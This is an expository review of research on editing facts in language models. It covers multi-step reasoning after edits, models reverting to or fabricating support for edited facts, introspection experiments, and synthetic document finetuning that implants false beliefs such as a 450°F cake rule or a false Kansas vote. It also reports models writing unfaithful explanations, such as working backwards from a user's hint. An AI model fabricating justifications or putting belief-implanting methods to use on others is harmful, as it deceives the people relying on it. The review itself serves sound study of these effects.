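
Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, traced how models complete sentences such as "The capital of the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of is". Mathews was an American baseball player, so the answer is Washington. When a model gets such a question right without writing out its reasoning, the computation has three stages:

1. Early layers work out the intermediate entity, the United States, at the end of the words that describe it. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, Yao and colleagues could first detect it around layer 6 on average.
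2. Attention carries the intermediate entity to the last token of the prompt, where it appears around layer 13.
3. Later layers look up the entity's capital, and the answer appears around layer 19.

This account was tested by replacing the intermediate entity at the last token. In a question about the currency of the Eiffel Tower's country, for example, replacing France with China should change the answer to the renminbi. Such replacements had the expected effect in 85% of cases in Llama-3-8B and 97% in Qwen2.5-7B.

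Some methods would make Mathews British by changing the output of a late layer, around layer 29 in one example from Yao and colleagues. The model then gives the right answer about his citizenship, but by that layer it has already retrieved the capital of the United States.

Editing an early layer, as ROME does, creates a different problem. Suppose the edit instead changes the capital of the United States. ROME's edit takes effect when the words "United States" pass through the edited layer, but the question about Mathews doesn't contain them. The intermediate entity may form only after that layer, in which case the edit has no effect. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) describes a version of this "hopping too late" problem. Its remedy, writing the fact into several layers, raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points,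 nearly doubling it.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, shows that different methods fail on opposite halves of the problem. These are the ranges for three models with 7 to 8 billion weights:

| Method | The edit changes an earlier step | The edit changes the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on the new fact | 30% | 81–89% |
| AlphaEdit | 46–53% | 2–12% |

Finetuning does well when the edit changes the last step because the answer is then the word the model was trained to produce. When the edit changes an earlier step, the answer is a different word. In 25% to 56% of their errors on those questions, models trained by finetuning or by Yao and colleagues' method gave the intermediate entity, such as "Japan" when asked for a head of state.

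Shi then took the activations at the phrase that describes the intermediate entity and compared them with the unedited model's representations of the old and new entities. At layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, the share of questions where the activations were closer to the new entity rose from 23% before the edit to only 38% after finetuning. The finetuned model could output "Japan", but in most cases the layers that retrieve the head of state still received a representation closer to that of the old country.

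### Replacing Texas with California

A consequence can follow easily when researchers directly change the intermediate step that leads to it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Using a more interpretable network that approximates the model, they found groups of features for Texas, for capitals and for saying "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features found using a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

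The swap supplied a representation of California in the form that later layers normally use, and early enough for them to use it. The link to Sacramento came from the model's existing knowledge. By contrast, a weight edit is usually meant to make the model output a certain word after a certain prompt. Many changes to the weights can do that without producing a usable representation of California in the middle of the computation.

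Shi's experiments support this explanation, because the same kind of swap also works in edited models. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the edited model's activations for the intermediate entity with the unedited model's representation of the new entity raised accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55% across the weight-editing methods that had done poorly. The edited models could still take the second step when given the right input.

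The Texas example was chosen from the cases that worked. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that some replacements needed a stronger intervention, especially when the new entity wasn't a US state. The swap also lasts for only one run. It shows that the model can carry a change forward, but not that it would keep all its answers about Dallas consistent.

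### Methods that train or edit the chain

Several recent methods try to make weight edits do what the swap does. *K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) first edits the fact with MEMIT. It then takes related facts from a database and adds edits such as "The spouse of the United Kingdom Prime Minister is Akshata Murty", which leave out Sunak's name so that the model has to connect the two facts.

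CaKE, a method from Yao and colleagues, finetunes the model on small exercises that use the new fact. For example, an exercise might say that Japan is colored green and ask for the capital of the country colored green.

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue in *ACE* that the intermediate entity acts through "query neurons", which activate the "value neurons" that hold information about the answer. Their method edits the layers with the most important neurons of both types. Its accuracy in Qwen3-8B fell by 22% when they skipped the top three query layers and by 40% when they skipped the top two value layers.

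*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit-based method that estimates which connections in the network matter for a multi-step question, then trains only the parts of the network that contain them. In GPT-2 Large, this gave 67.7% accuracy on 1,000 cases, compared with 39.3% for training the whole network and 26.0% for training only the MLP layers. Training only the layers where a fact is stored was apparently not enough for the model to use the changed fact in multi-step questions.

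All four methods improved on the alternatives their developers tested:

| Method | Model | Accuracy on multi-step questions | Best alternative in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-Edit | GPT-J | 14.5% | 9.2% (MEND, which trains a second network to compute edits) |
| CaKE | Llama-3-8B | 57.3% | 27.6% (finetuning) |
| ACE | Qwen3-8B | 58.2% | 28.8% (ROME) |
| Circuit-based editing | GPT-J | 59.3% | 56.3% (CaKE) |

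The rows aren't comparable. Yang and colleagues, for example, kept only questions that the unedited model answered correctly and gave the model worked examples of reasoning.

A larger doubt is whether these methods make a model more consistent in general or prepare it for the chains in the test. K-Edit does some of both. When Markowitz and colleagues removed the tested links from its additional edits, GPT-J's accuracy was 11.5%, compared with 8.1% for MEMIT alone, so about half of K-Edit's gain over MEMIT remained.

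CaKE does worse at carrying a changed fact through to its consequences. When Shi retested it on questions where the edit changes an earlier step, it scored between 27% and 34%, no better than plain finetuning. Its advantage came from questions whose answers were already in its training text.

ACE and circuit-based editing use the test chains to decide where to edit, though they don't train on the test answers. Yang and colleagues chose layers by running the dataset's multi-step questions through the model, and Zhao and colleagues found each circuit from the original version of the chain. In practice, someone who edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome doesn't know whether users will ask about its currency, its mayor or its nearest airport. Zhao and colleagues found that circuits for different questions overlap far more than chance would predict, so one circuit might eventually serve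 many edits, but they tested only one edit at a time.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) excludes the multi-step questions from editing but edits the other changed facts along each chain. Its score also measures only whether the new answer is more probable than the old one.

The best evidence for a more general effect comes from Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, which finetunes the model on the new fact without using any multi-step questions. It adds a penalty that pulls the activations for a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" towards the model's representation of Japan. LEGIBLE scored 62% to 71% on questions where the edit changes an earlier step, and it did as well on questions whose descriptive phrase had never appeared in training.

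But this carry-through comes with less selective editing. Of the facts of the same type that the unedited model knew about other subjects, only 46% to 66% survived a LEGIBLE edit. More survived than with finetuning, but AlphaEdit preserved at least 93%. LEGIBLE's results also concern chains of facts, so it is unclear whether it would help with reversed statements or with the counting and comparison problems of Hua and colleagues.

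### What to compare an edited model with

Unedited models also miss many of these questions. Zhong and colleagues used only chains in which GPT-J could state every fact, and it still missed 59.5% of the questions. On Shi's chains, the unedited models scored 51% to 54% with their original facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) note in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that earlier research had found that models struggle with two-step questions when they can't write out their reasoning. A score of 30% after an edit is therefore poor, but much of the shortfall from 100% would exist without the edit.

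The unedited model's score can also be too high a standard for an edited model. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, presumably because the two cities often appear together in text. No such shortcut exists for an invented fact, so an edited model has to take both steps. A fairer test is to teach a model facts about fictional people and compare its score with its score when the question names the intermediate entity. In Shi's test of this kind, Llama-3-8B scored 67% when the question named the entity. When the question didn't, the model scored 17% after finetuning and 49% after LEGIBLE.

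A fair way to measure edits to real facts is to take the chains a model could complete before the edit and count the share it can still complete afterwards. That share was 32% to 38% for CaKE and 68% to 81% for LEGIBLE.

People miss consequences too, but they can correct themselves on reflection, as David Lewis did with his beliefs about a street and a railway. The closest equivalent for a model is reasoning in writing before it answers. When Zhong and colleagues had GPT-J do this, its accuracy after ROME edits rose from 7.4% to 19.9%, about half the 39.5% that the unedited model reached under the same conditions.

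## What happens to a model's explanations after a fact is changed

Most of an unedited model's knowledge about a subject fits the answer it gives, but after an edit, most of that knowledge still fits the old answer. When edited models are asked to explain their answers, their explanations tend to return to the old fact, contradict themselves without settling on either answer, or include made-up support for the new one. A single explanation can do more than one of these.

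### Going back to the old fact

Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, studied edited models in conversation. They used MEMIT to insert 50 false facts, one at a time, into Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from 2023, and kept only the edits that worked when the model was asked about the fact directly. GPT-4 then played an ordinary user for up to five turns. It asked about the edited fact, brought up related facts without revealing the old or new answer, and then asked about the edited fact again.

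One edit changed the model's answer for who wrote the horror novel *Misery* from Stephen King to the biologist Richard Dawkins. The model gave the new answer at first, but when the conversation turned to Dawkins, it correctly described him as a biologist and then retracted its answer about the book. In 38% of the conversations, the model gave the new answer, contradicted it and returned to the original one.

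Related facts had a similar effect in a larger test on 2,000 edits. When Ma and colleagues reworded the question after a ROME edit, the old answer came back 2.2% of the time. When they kept the original wording but put a Wikipedia passage about the subject before it, the old answer came back 26.3% of the time, even though they had removed that answer from the passage. The new answer appeared in only 55.7% of responses, compared with 99.9% without the passage. MEMIT's edits were more robust, but the old answer still came back 14.5% of the time. Ma and colleagues conclude that edits suppress the original answers without erasing them. Edits to popular subjects were also more likely to fail when the question was reworded, perhaps because a model contains more information about those subjects that conflicts with the edit.

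Models dropped the new answer even more often when the user expressed doubt. They kept it in 16.9% of cases after ROME edits, and in 1.3% when the edit was only in the prompt. This is weaker evidence that the old knowledge had resurfaced, because one of the two prompts named the old answer and included an agreement and apology written as the model's own. A model could therefore revert by going along with the user.

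A model can also include the new fact in its reasoning and still answer with the old one. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. One edit changed the constellation of the star Tau Herculis from Hercules to "Hornax". The model began its reasoning with Hornax, but then wrote that this was the Latin name for Hercules, and also the name of the star, and so answered "Hercules".

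### Contradiction without a settled answer

In another 22% of the conversations that Ma and colleagues studied, the model took back the new answer but didn't return to the old one. In the *Misery* example, the model would deny that Dawkins wrote the book but wouldn't name King as the author. The model also contradicted itself when it went back to the old answer, so the total rate of self-contradiction is higher than 22%.

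An example from Ren and colleagues shows how a model can end up with no answer. An edit changed the spouse of Atreus, a king of Mycenae in Greek myth, to Darius III, a king of Persia. The model first described Atreus as a Persian king too, which put the couple in the same empire. It then wrote that Atreus was a Greek name and that it had checked the records and found no Persian king by that name. It concluded that he had no verified spouse and that the question probably confused Greek and Persian figures.

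Another edit changed the father of Eteocles, a son of Oedipus in Greek myth, to Dagobert. The model's reasoning began "Dagobert?" and continued "Wait, no". It then identified Eteocles as a king of the Franks, gave Clovis I as his father, and dismissed Dagobert as a later king. Ren and colleagues class this as a conflict between the edit and the model's existing knowledge, but the model didn't revert to Oedipus. Several Frankish kings were called Dagobert, so the edit apparently led the model to place Eteocles in Frankish history and then to reject Dagobert because a more famous Frankish king seemed a likelier father.

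### Making up support for the new fact

Ma and colleagues found obvious fabrications in 78% of their conversations, such as the claim that nuclear power plants had influenced southern hip hop. In 16% of conversations, the model described a real person or thing as fictional. For example, it described the actress Ellie Kemper as a character played by another actress, Elizabeth Banks. Calling someone fictional avoids a contradiction, since facts about the real person no longer conflict with the edit. Ma and colleagues think the model invents such material to support its confused answers or to avoid answering.

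Some of these fabrications probably weren't caused by editing, since small models from 2023 often made things up. Ma and colleagues show that the unedited model kept to the right answer about *Misery* when questioned, but one conversation isn't enough to tell how much of the 78% the edits caused. GPT-4 was also told to look for confusion, so the rates are probably higher than in casual use.

The reasoning model studied by Ren and colleagues sometimes built a story around the new answer. After an edit gave Kanye West a child named William Walker Scranton, the model's reasoning described William Walker as a character West had played in *The Pursuit of Happyness*, a film West wasn't in. It then misinterpreted the question as a request for the character's real name, and its final answer didn't mention a child. The story did connect the two names, and that connection was all the edit had supplied.

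### How often a reasoning model uses the new fact

Ren and colleagues also measured how often the reasoning model's answers followed an edit. They compared weight edits with retrieval from an external store of facts. These are the results when each edit started from the original model:

| Method | Edited fact | Reworded question | Consequences | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 15.5% |
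| ROME | 36.0% | 42.0% | 18.0% | 3.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0% | 24.0% | 8.9% | 13.5% |
| Retrieval | 85.0% | 84.0% | 41.9% | 15.5% |

AlphaEdit, which is designed to leave the outputs for other facts unchanged, did better than ROME on unrelated questions but only half as well as ROME on questions about consequences. Retrieval did much better than both, except on unrelated questions, where it was only slightly better than AlphaEdit.

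Reasoning seems to make weight edits less reliable. AlphaEdit succeeded on 43% of the edited facts in the reasoning model, compared with 83% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model of the same size and family. The non-reasoning model had to answer within 50 tokens, which left little room to revise an answer. The reasoning model had 1,024 tokens, but some of its failures may have occurred because it ran out of tokens before answering.

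After 100 AlphaEdit edits in a row, the model could still reason about as well as before, although the new facts often didn't survive its reasoning. It averaged 53.1% on five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 53.5% before editing. ROME did damage the model's reasoning, and after 100 ROME edits the model solved none of the problems.

### Why small edits might do wide damage

Ren and colleagues explain this kind of collapse by looking at how activations vary. They record one layer's activations on n texts, subtract the average, and find the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most and least. A number called the singular value, σ, measures the variation along each direction, and the typical size of the activations along it is σ/√n. If an edit shifts the activations by c along a direction, the relative change is

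R = |c| / (σ/√n) = √n |c| / σ

Suppose activations typically have size 10 along one direction and 0.001 along another. An edit that shifts both by 0.01 changes the first by a thousandth of its usual size and the second by ten times its usual size. Real layers are even more uneven. At layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value was about 40 million times the smallest. If successive edits all shift activations in the same direction, R grows in proportion to the number of edits. Ren and colleagues argue that these distortions pass through later layers and eventually damage unrelated knowledge and reasoning.

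The arithmetic is right, but it may not explain the damage. A large relative change does harm only if later layers use that direction, and Ren and colleagues don't assume that the weak directions carry anything important. After a single edit to the reasoning model with AlphaEdit, MEMIT or ROME, R exceeded 1 for 4,095 of the 4,096 directions at six of the seven layers they measured. The three methods' average R values were almost identical at most of these layers, even though ROME went on to destroy the model's reasoning and AlphaEdit did not.

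Over a longer series of edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ROME's results were worse on every measure when R was larger, with correlations between −0.86 and −0.91. AlphaEdit showed no significant correlations. ROME's correlations are hard to interpret, because R and the damage could both grow with the number of edits without one causing the other. Ren and colleagues call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis. It could explain why a model loses the ability to reason, but not why a model that still reasons well goes back to Hercules.

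### When a picture contradicts the edit

Models that process both images and text can reject an edit that contradicts the image they are given. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied three such models with seven billion weights. In one example, a model received a photograph of the central library of UNAM, the national university in Mexico City, together with an edit stating that the institution was Brasenose College, Oxford. The model identified UNAM in its reasoning, explicitly rejected the edit, and gave the original answer. A test with teacher forcing would have counted this edit as a success.

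Huang and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the answer was right and the reasoning relied on the new fact. When the prompt contained the new fact, Vision-R1, which reasons before answering, succeeded 57.2% of the time if the photograph was compatible with the edit and 10.8% if it wasn't. LLaVA-1.5, an older model that doesn't write out reasoning, scored 99.7% and 92.3%. They attribute the difference to reasoning. But Qwen2.5-VL, which they describe as having no built-in reasoning, scored lower than Vision-R1, at 23.7% and 6.1%. Some models may just be less likely to accept a statement that conflicts with the image or with what they learned in training.

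These rejections also differ from the model's return to Stephen King. A photograph is evidence within the prompt, so it is reasonable for a model to rely on it over an unsupported sentence. The results don't show that stored knowledge would override the edit in the same way.

They also found that changing Vision-R1's weights often destroyed the format in which it writes its reasoning. After ordinary finetuning, none of its outputs had a valid format, so there was no properly formed explanation to assess. Another method, GRACE, stores each edit under the exact input that should trigger it. In Qwen2.5-VL, it succeeded on 91.2% of the original questions but only 0.2% of reworded ones, and 0.3% when the question came with a different photograph of the same thing.

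The editing method CRANE retrieves edits from a store and trains the model to follow them. In the training examples, the model acknowledges the picture and then answers according to the edit. A later stage rewards it for using a word such as "however" or "but" and referring to the new fact. The resulting model followed the edit in 96.9% of conflicts. This is a good result for an editing method, but the training makes the explanations less informative. The model has learned how a justification for any inserted fact should read, so its justification reveals little about how it weighed the picture.

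### Explaining a word the model didn't choose

In steering experiments, researchers can insert an answer and then test whether the model correctly explains where it came from. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) showed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Lindsey then forced the response to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model normally answered that the word was an accident.

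When Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations before the forced word, the model now often accepted the word as intentional and invented a reason why it had come to mind. In the "bread" example, the reason was so strange that the model backed away from it. In another example, the reason was plausible and the model stated it confidently.

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the vector after the forced word didn't have a similar effect, so the model wasn't relying only on the word in the text when it claimed to have meant it. It apparently also checked its earlier activations for signs that it had planned to say "bread", and the added vector resembled such a plan. The claim was wrong but had a real internal basis. The reason the model gave for choosing the word had no such basis, because the idea of bread came only from the experiment.

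Models can sometimes detect this kind of interference when a prompt warns them about it. When a concept was planted at the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed and named it about 20% of the time, and it reported none in 100 trials where nothing had been planted. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, also found no false alarms. Detection was strongest when the model was acting as its trained assistant character, which suggests that the ability comes largely from training done after the model first learns to predict text.

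*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment in large open models. The models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify the planted concept, and they often reported one that hadn't been planted. An edited model that writes "Wait, no" may similarly detect a conflict without being able to identify which of the two facts was edited in. The comparison is only suggestive, because a planted vector disturbs a single run, whereas an edit changes the weights that the model would need to detect anything unusual.

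### Addition, hints and unfamiliar names

Unedited models also give explanations that don't match how they reached an answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another computes that the sum ends in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they produce 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

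The explanation describes a correct way to add the numbers, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. They suggest that in training the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations people have written, and separately learns whatever internal method predicts the right number.

A hint about the answer can also shape the steps that supposedly lead to it. In another example, the model had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The model couldn't easily calculate the cosine, so it worked backwards from the hint and wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The written steps look like a calculation that happens to confirm the user's answer.

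A reader commenting on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of this research, compared the backward reasoning to the way the model writes rhymes. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet, features for the word "rabbit" were active before it began the line ending in that word, and they influenced the words leading up to it. Choosing the ending first is useful in writing poetry, but it is a poor way to check arithmetic.

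Lindsey and colleagues also found a mechanism that helps determine whether the model invents details. In conversation, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar people and things suppress them. When asked which sport was played by Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model responded with an apology and said it had no record of him. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model answered that he played chess.

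This may help explain why edited models invent details so readily. After an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the tower is still familiar to the model, so nothing triggers a refusal when a user asks how it got there, even though the model has no stored answer. None of these experiments tested this in an edited model.

### Where the explanations come from

These results could mean that a model takes whatever answer is already present and writes reasons to suit it, or that its reasons come from the same knowledge as its answers. In the second case, the reasons are some evidence of what the model knows.

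In the hint and planted-word examples, the answer came from outside and the model produced a justification for it, which strongly favours the view that models write reasons to suit their answers. Kanye West's film role looks like another reason written to fit. The addition example shows that an explanation needn't describe the computation behind an answer, although the model clearly knew something about addition both when answering and when explaining.

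But edited models return to the original fact while explaining their answers more often than they would if they only wrote reasons to suit those answers. The return to *Misery*'s original author and the effect of the Wikipedia passages suggest that explanations also draw on stored knowledge that the edit left in place. That knowledge can't be identical to what produces the direct answer, or the edit would have changed both. This fits the evidence that models rely on partly different components when the form of a question changes.

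The most plausible account combines the two. The text so far gives the model an answer to justify, the model draws on its stored knowledge to explain it, and sometimes it detects a conflict between the answer and that knowledge. Invention should then be most common when little of the stored knowledge conflicts with the answer, as with the cosine of a large number. Reversion should be most common for well-known subjects, especially when the conversation includes other facts about them. The results on popular subjects suggest this, but none of these studies varied the strength of the model's knowledge separately from the pressure to justify an answer.

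Results from edited models are hard to apply to unedited ones. An edit deliberately creates a conflict between one answer and everything around it, so the rates that Ma and colleagues report are not estimates of how often unedited models invent explanations. The addition and hint examples do come from an unedited model, but they are a few selected cases from one model released in 2024, so they show that such mismatches occur without establishing how common they are. An explanation can also be useful without accurately describing the model's own processing. For example, a reader can use the model's schoolbook method to check that 36 and 59 make 95, even though finding out how the model got 95 requires looking inside it.

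## Implanting a false fact by training on a whole account of the world

Edited models often return to the original fact because almost everything else they have learned still supports it. Researchers can try to change this related knowledge too, by training the model on thousands of documents written as if the new fact were true. Facts implanted this way often survive questioning and reasoning that undo other edits, although claims that contradict basic science are still easily undone.

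### Facts that a model can recite but not use

An older experiment helps explain why many documents might work better than one sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work in six sentences. The researchers then finetuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on questions about the other half, whose biographies had also been in the training data.

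With one biography per person, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. Varied retellings changed this:

| What the model read about each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five biographies, reworded, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies, reworded and reordered | 96.6% |

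The variation had to be among texts about the same person. When each person had only one biography, with its sentences in a random order, accuracy was 4.4%. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem, even after 1,350 passes through the single biographies.

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find where in a biography the model's activations began to encode each fact. When the model was trained on one biography per person, a probe predicted the employer with only about 2% accuracy until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy rose to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned the employer as the next part of a particular passage. It could produce "Meta Platforms" after the birth date, university and subject, but not from the person's name alone. When the model was trained on five varied biographies per person, the probe predicted all six facts almost perfectly before any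 of them appeared in the text.

A fact that appears in only one text can be inseparable from that text's wording and order. When the wording and order vary, a person's name is the only reliable clue to their employer, so the model learns to connect the two directly. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) train small models on an entirely invented vocabulary and shuffle all the training sentences to avoid tying facts to the text around them.

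A model can learn to answer questions about people whose own biographies aren't retold in varied ways. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into training from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with one biography per person. Retelling some people's biographies in varied ways also improved answers about people with only one. The model seems to have learned a general way of storing facts about people and applied it to those with a single biography.

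### Writing the documents

*Synthetic document finetuning* applies this kind of variety to a false claim. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe the method, which builds on earlier research. One of their examples is the claim that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The process has five steps:

1. The researchers start from a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. In the cake example, professional bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.
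2. A language model lists the kinds of document that might mention each key fact in the description, such as textbooks and news articles.
3. It turns each kind into several ideas for specific documents, and writes a number of documents from each idea.
4. It criticises and revises each document to make it more realistic and more consistent with the description.
5. The researchers train the target model to predict the text of the documents, much as in its original training.

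The description specifies much of what a one-sentence edit leaves out. For example, if the false fact is that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, the description can explain whether a year on Earth is still the same length.

Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step greatly increased the model's belief in the claim, but they corrected this in June 2025. Because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts hadn't received the description, so some drafts were inconsistent with it. Once they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

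In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on 40,000 synthetic documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long. Writing the documents for one claim cost about $80 with the model they mostly used. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages to stop the model from bringing up the claim too often. For example, a model trained on false trial results for the drug Relyvrio mentioned the drug when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy. The researchers also began each synthetic document with a short tag, so that the model would learn to raise the subject only after the tag. Even with both measures, the models mentioned their implanted claims somewhat more often than an unedited model would.

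Researchers also use the method for other purposes. In 2026 Anthropic reported training Claude on synthetic documents that fit Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. This was one of three kinds of training that reduced misaligned behaviour in its tests.

### Measuring belief depth

Slocum and colleagues define *belief depth* as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They measured it with 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility:

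| Grade | Number of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the training cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022 |
| Event after the training cutoff | 5 | A failed uprising left Assad in power in Syria in December 2024 |

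The researchers implanted each claim separately in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, and compared three methods. The first was training on synthetic documents. The second was prompting, using the best of 20 persuasive prompts written by Claude. The third was AlphaEdit, a weight-editing method that accepts only short facts, so the researchers split the description into single-sentence claims. All three methods therefore had access to much of the narrative.

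The first tests checked whether the model used the claim when the task didn't mention it. For the cake claim, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for hot equipment in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The budget is relevant because hotter ovens may wear out sooner. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. AlphaEdit mostly failed, while prompting and document training both did well, though less so on practical tasks involving egregious claims.

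A false account can influence a model's answers to questions only indirectly related to it. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on the false claim that traders unconsciously favour prices based on Fibonacci numbers. In one transcript, they asked it to estimate the annual tuition revenue of graduate programmes combining psychology and quantitative finance in the north-eastern United States. It answered $66 million, and attributed the demand for these programmes partly to brain scans and a hedge fund's results, both invented for the training documents. The prompted model and the AlphaEdit model each estimated about $23 million. A single answer can't establish that the false claim caused the higher estimate, but the model clearly drew on the implanted account to explain it.

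### Pressure, debate and longer reasoning

Prompting did worse when the researchers challenged the models' beliefs. In one test, they told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The model trained on documents about the Kansas vote still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted model and the AlphaEdit model correctly answered that voters had rejected it. Across the 24 claims, this instruction weakened belief only slightly after document training but greatly after prompting.

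In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the claim over four turns. The document-trained model defended the Kansas result by citing high rural turnout and the campaign's emphasis on "reasonable restrictions", both from the invented description. The prompted model eventually apologised, after similar objections, for a story that didn't make sense. But against the document-trained model, Claude argued only that such a narrow win couldn't have had such immediate legal effects, and never mentioned the real result. That exchange tested whether the model could defend a story, which is easier than holding to it against good evidence.

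Good evidence had more effect, and belief in the implanted claims fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a full account of what really happened. Models seem to accept such documents in general, so this isn't necessarily a weakness of the method. When the search returned the false account instead, the unedited model accepted it about as readily as the edited model had accepted the true one for most kinds of claim, even though the unedited model had started with the correct belief.

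Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. While reasoning, it switched between the false and true versions in at most 10% of cases. In one answer about cakes, it described 350°F as common advice but still gave 450°F. By contrast, the reasoning model that Ren and colleagues edited with AlphaEdit and ROME often rejected the new fact as it reasoned. Slocum and colleagues caution that models may not have learned to use longer reasoning to question their beliefs, and that future models might.

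### Belief or pretence

Because prompting did so well in the tests of indirect use, a model that passes them may only be pretending to believe the false fact. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes this objection to earlier tests by Wang and colleagues, which used two kinds of multiple-choice question, an open question, and a choice between full descriptions of the true and false versions. The post reports training Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents containing a false claim about honey spoiling. The trained model scored between 48% and 78% on the four tests, while an unedited model told to pretend the claim was true scored 100% on all of them.

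The tests therefore can't distinguish belief from pretence. To address this, Slocum and colleagues gave an unedited model a similar instruction to pretend. It did well on direct questions but poorly when they also told it to examine its own reasoning. They then created situations where a false answer could hurt someone. For subtle claims and events before the cutoff, the pretending model kept to the false version much less often than the document-trained model.

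This is good evidence that document training does more than teach a model to role-play, but the test involving harm isn't conclusive. The Alignment Forum post describes a similar test using the claim that bleach is a good sports drink, but the results were unclear, perhaps because the model hadn't learned the claim well. The post also describes the reasoning model R1 giving harmful answers in a scenario it described as fictional in its reasoning, so a model can do harm while role-playing.

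A more direct test changes how the training text presents the claim. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, the notice also identified the false details. Both notices weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. The model could easily recognise such a notice when asked whether a document was trustworthy, but it still learned the claim from the text below it.

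An instruction to pretend had a much larger effect. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began by telling it that certain claims were false and that it must act as if they were true. When they removed this instruction after training, the model no longer stated the claims. The same instruction had a weaker effect at the top of ordinary documents. A model can therefore learn to state a false claim only when told to pretend, at least when the training conversations explicitly present the claim as pretence. The researchers suggest that the training changes a part of the model used for role-play without changing its usual truthful character, but they didn't test this by examining the model's internals.

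### Claims that contradict basic science

The method is least reliable for egregiously false claims. After training on documents about inverse-cube gravity, a model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text that stated the law. The model had learned to calculate with the new formula without losing what it knew about gravity. Wang and colleagues had found much the same in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which recognised the true law once it could compare descriptions of both laws.

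The cake claim is also graded egregious, so the examples in which it succeeds are the method's best results on a difficult kind of claim. Neither prompting nor document training did well on egregious claims when the model had to compare full accounts of the true and false versions.

Training tended to work better on claims to which the unedited model already assigned a higher probability. Slocum and colleagues measured this probability using the false option in multiple-choice questions, and it explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most of their tests. The model's plausibility ratings for each claim were less informative. Egregious claims also needed more distinct documents. For a false claim about programming practice, belief was 80% after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50% when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents for the same amount of training.

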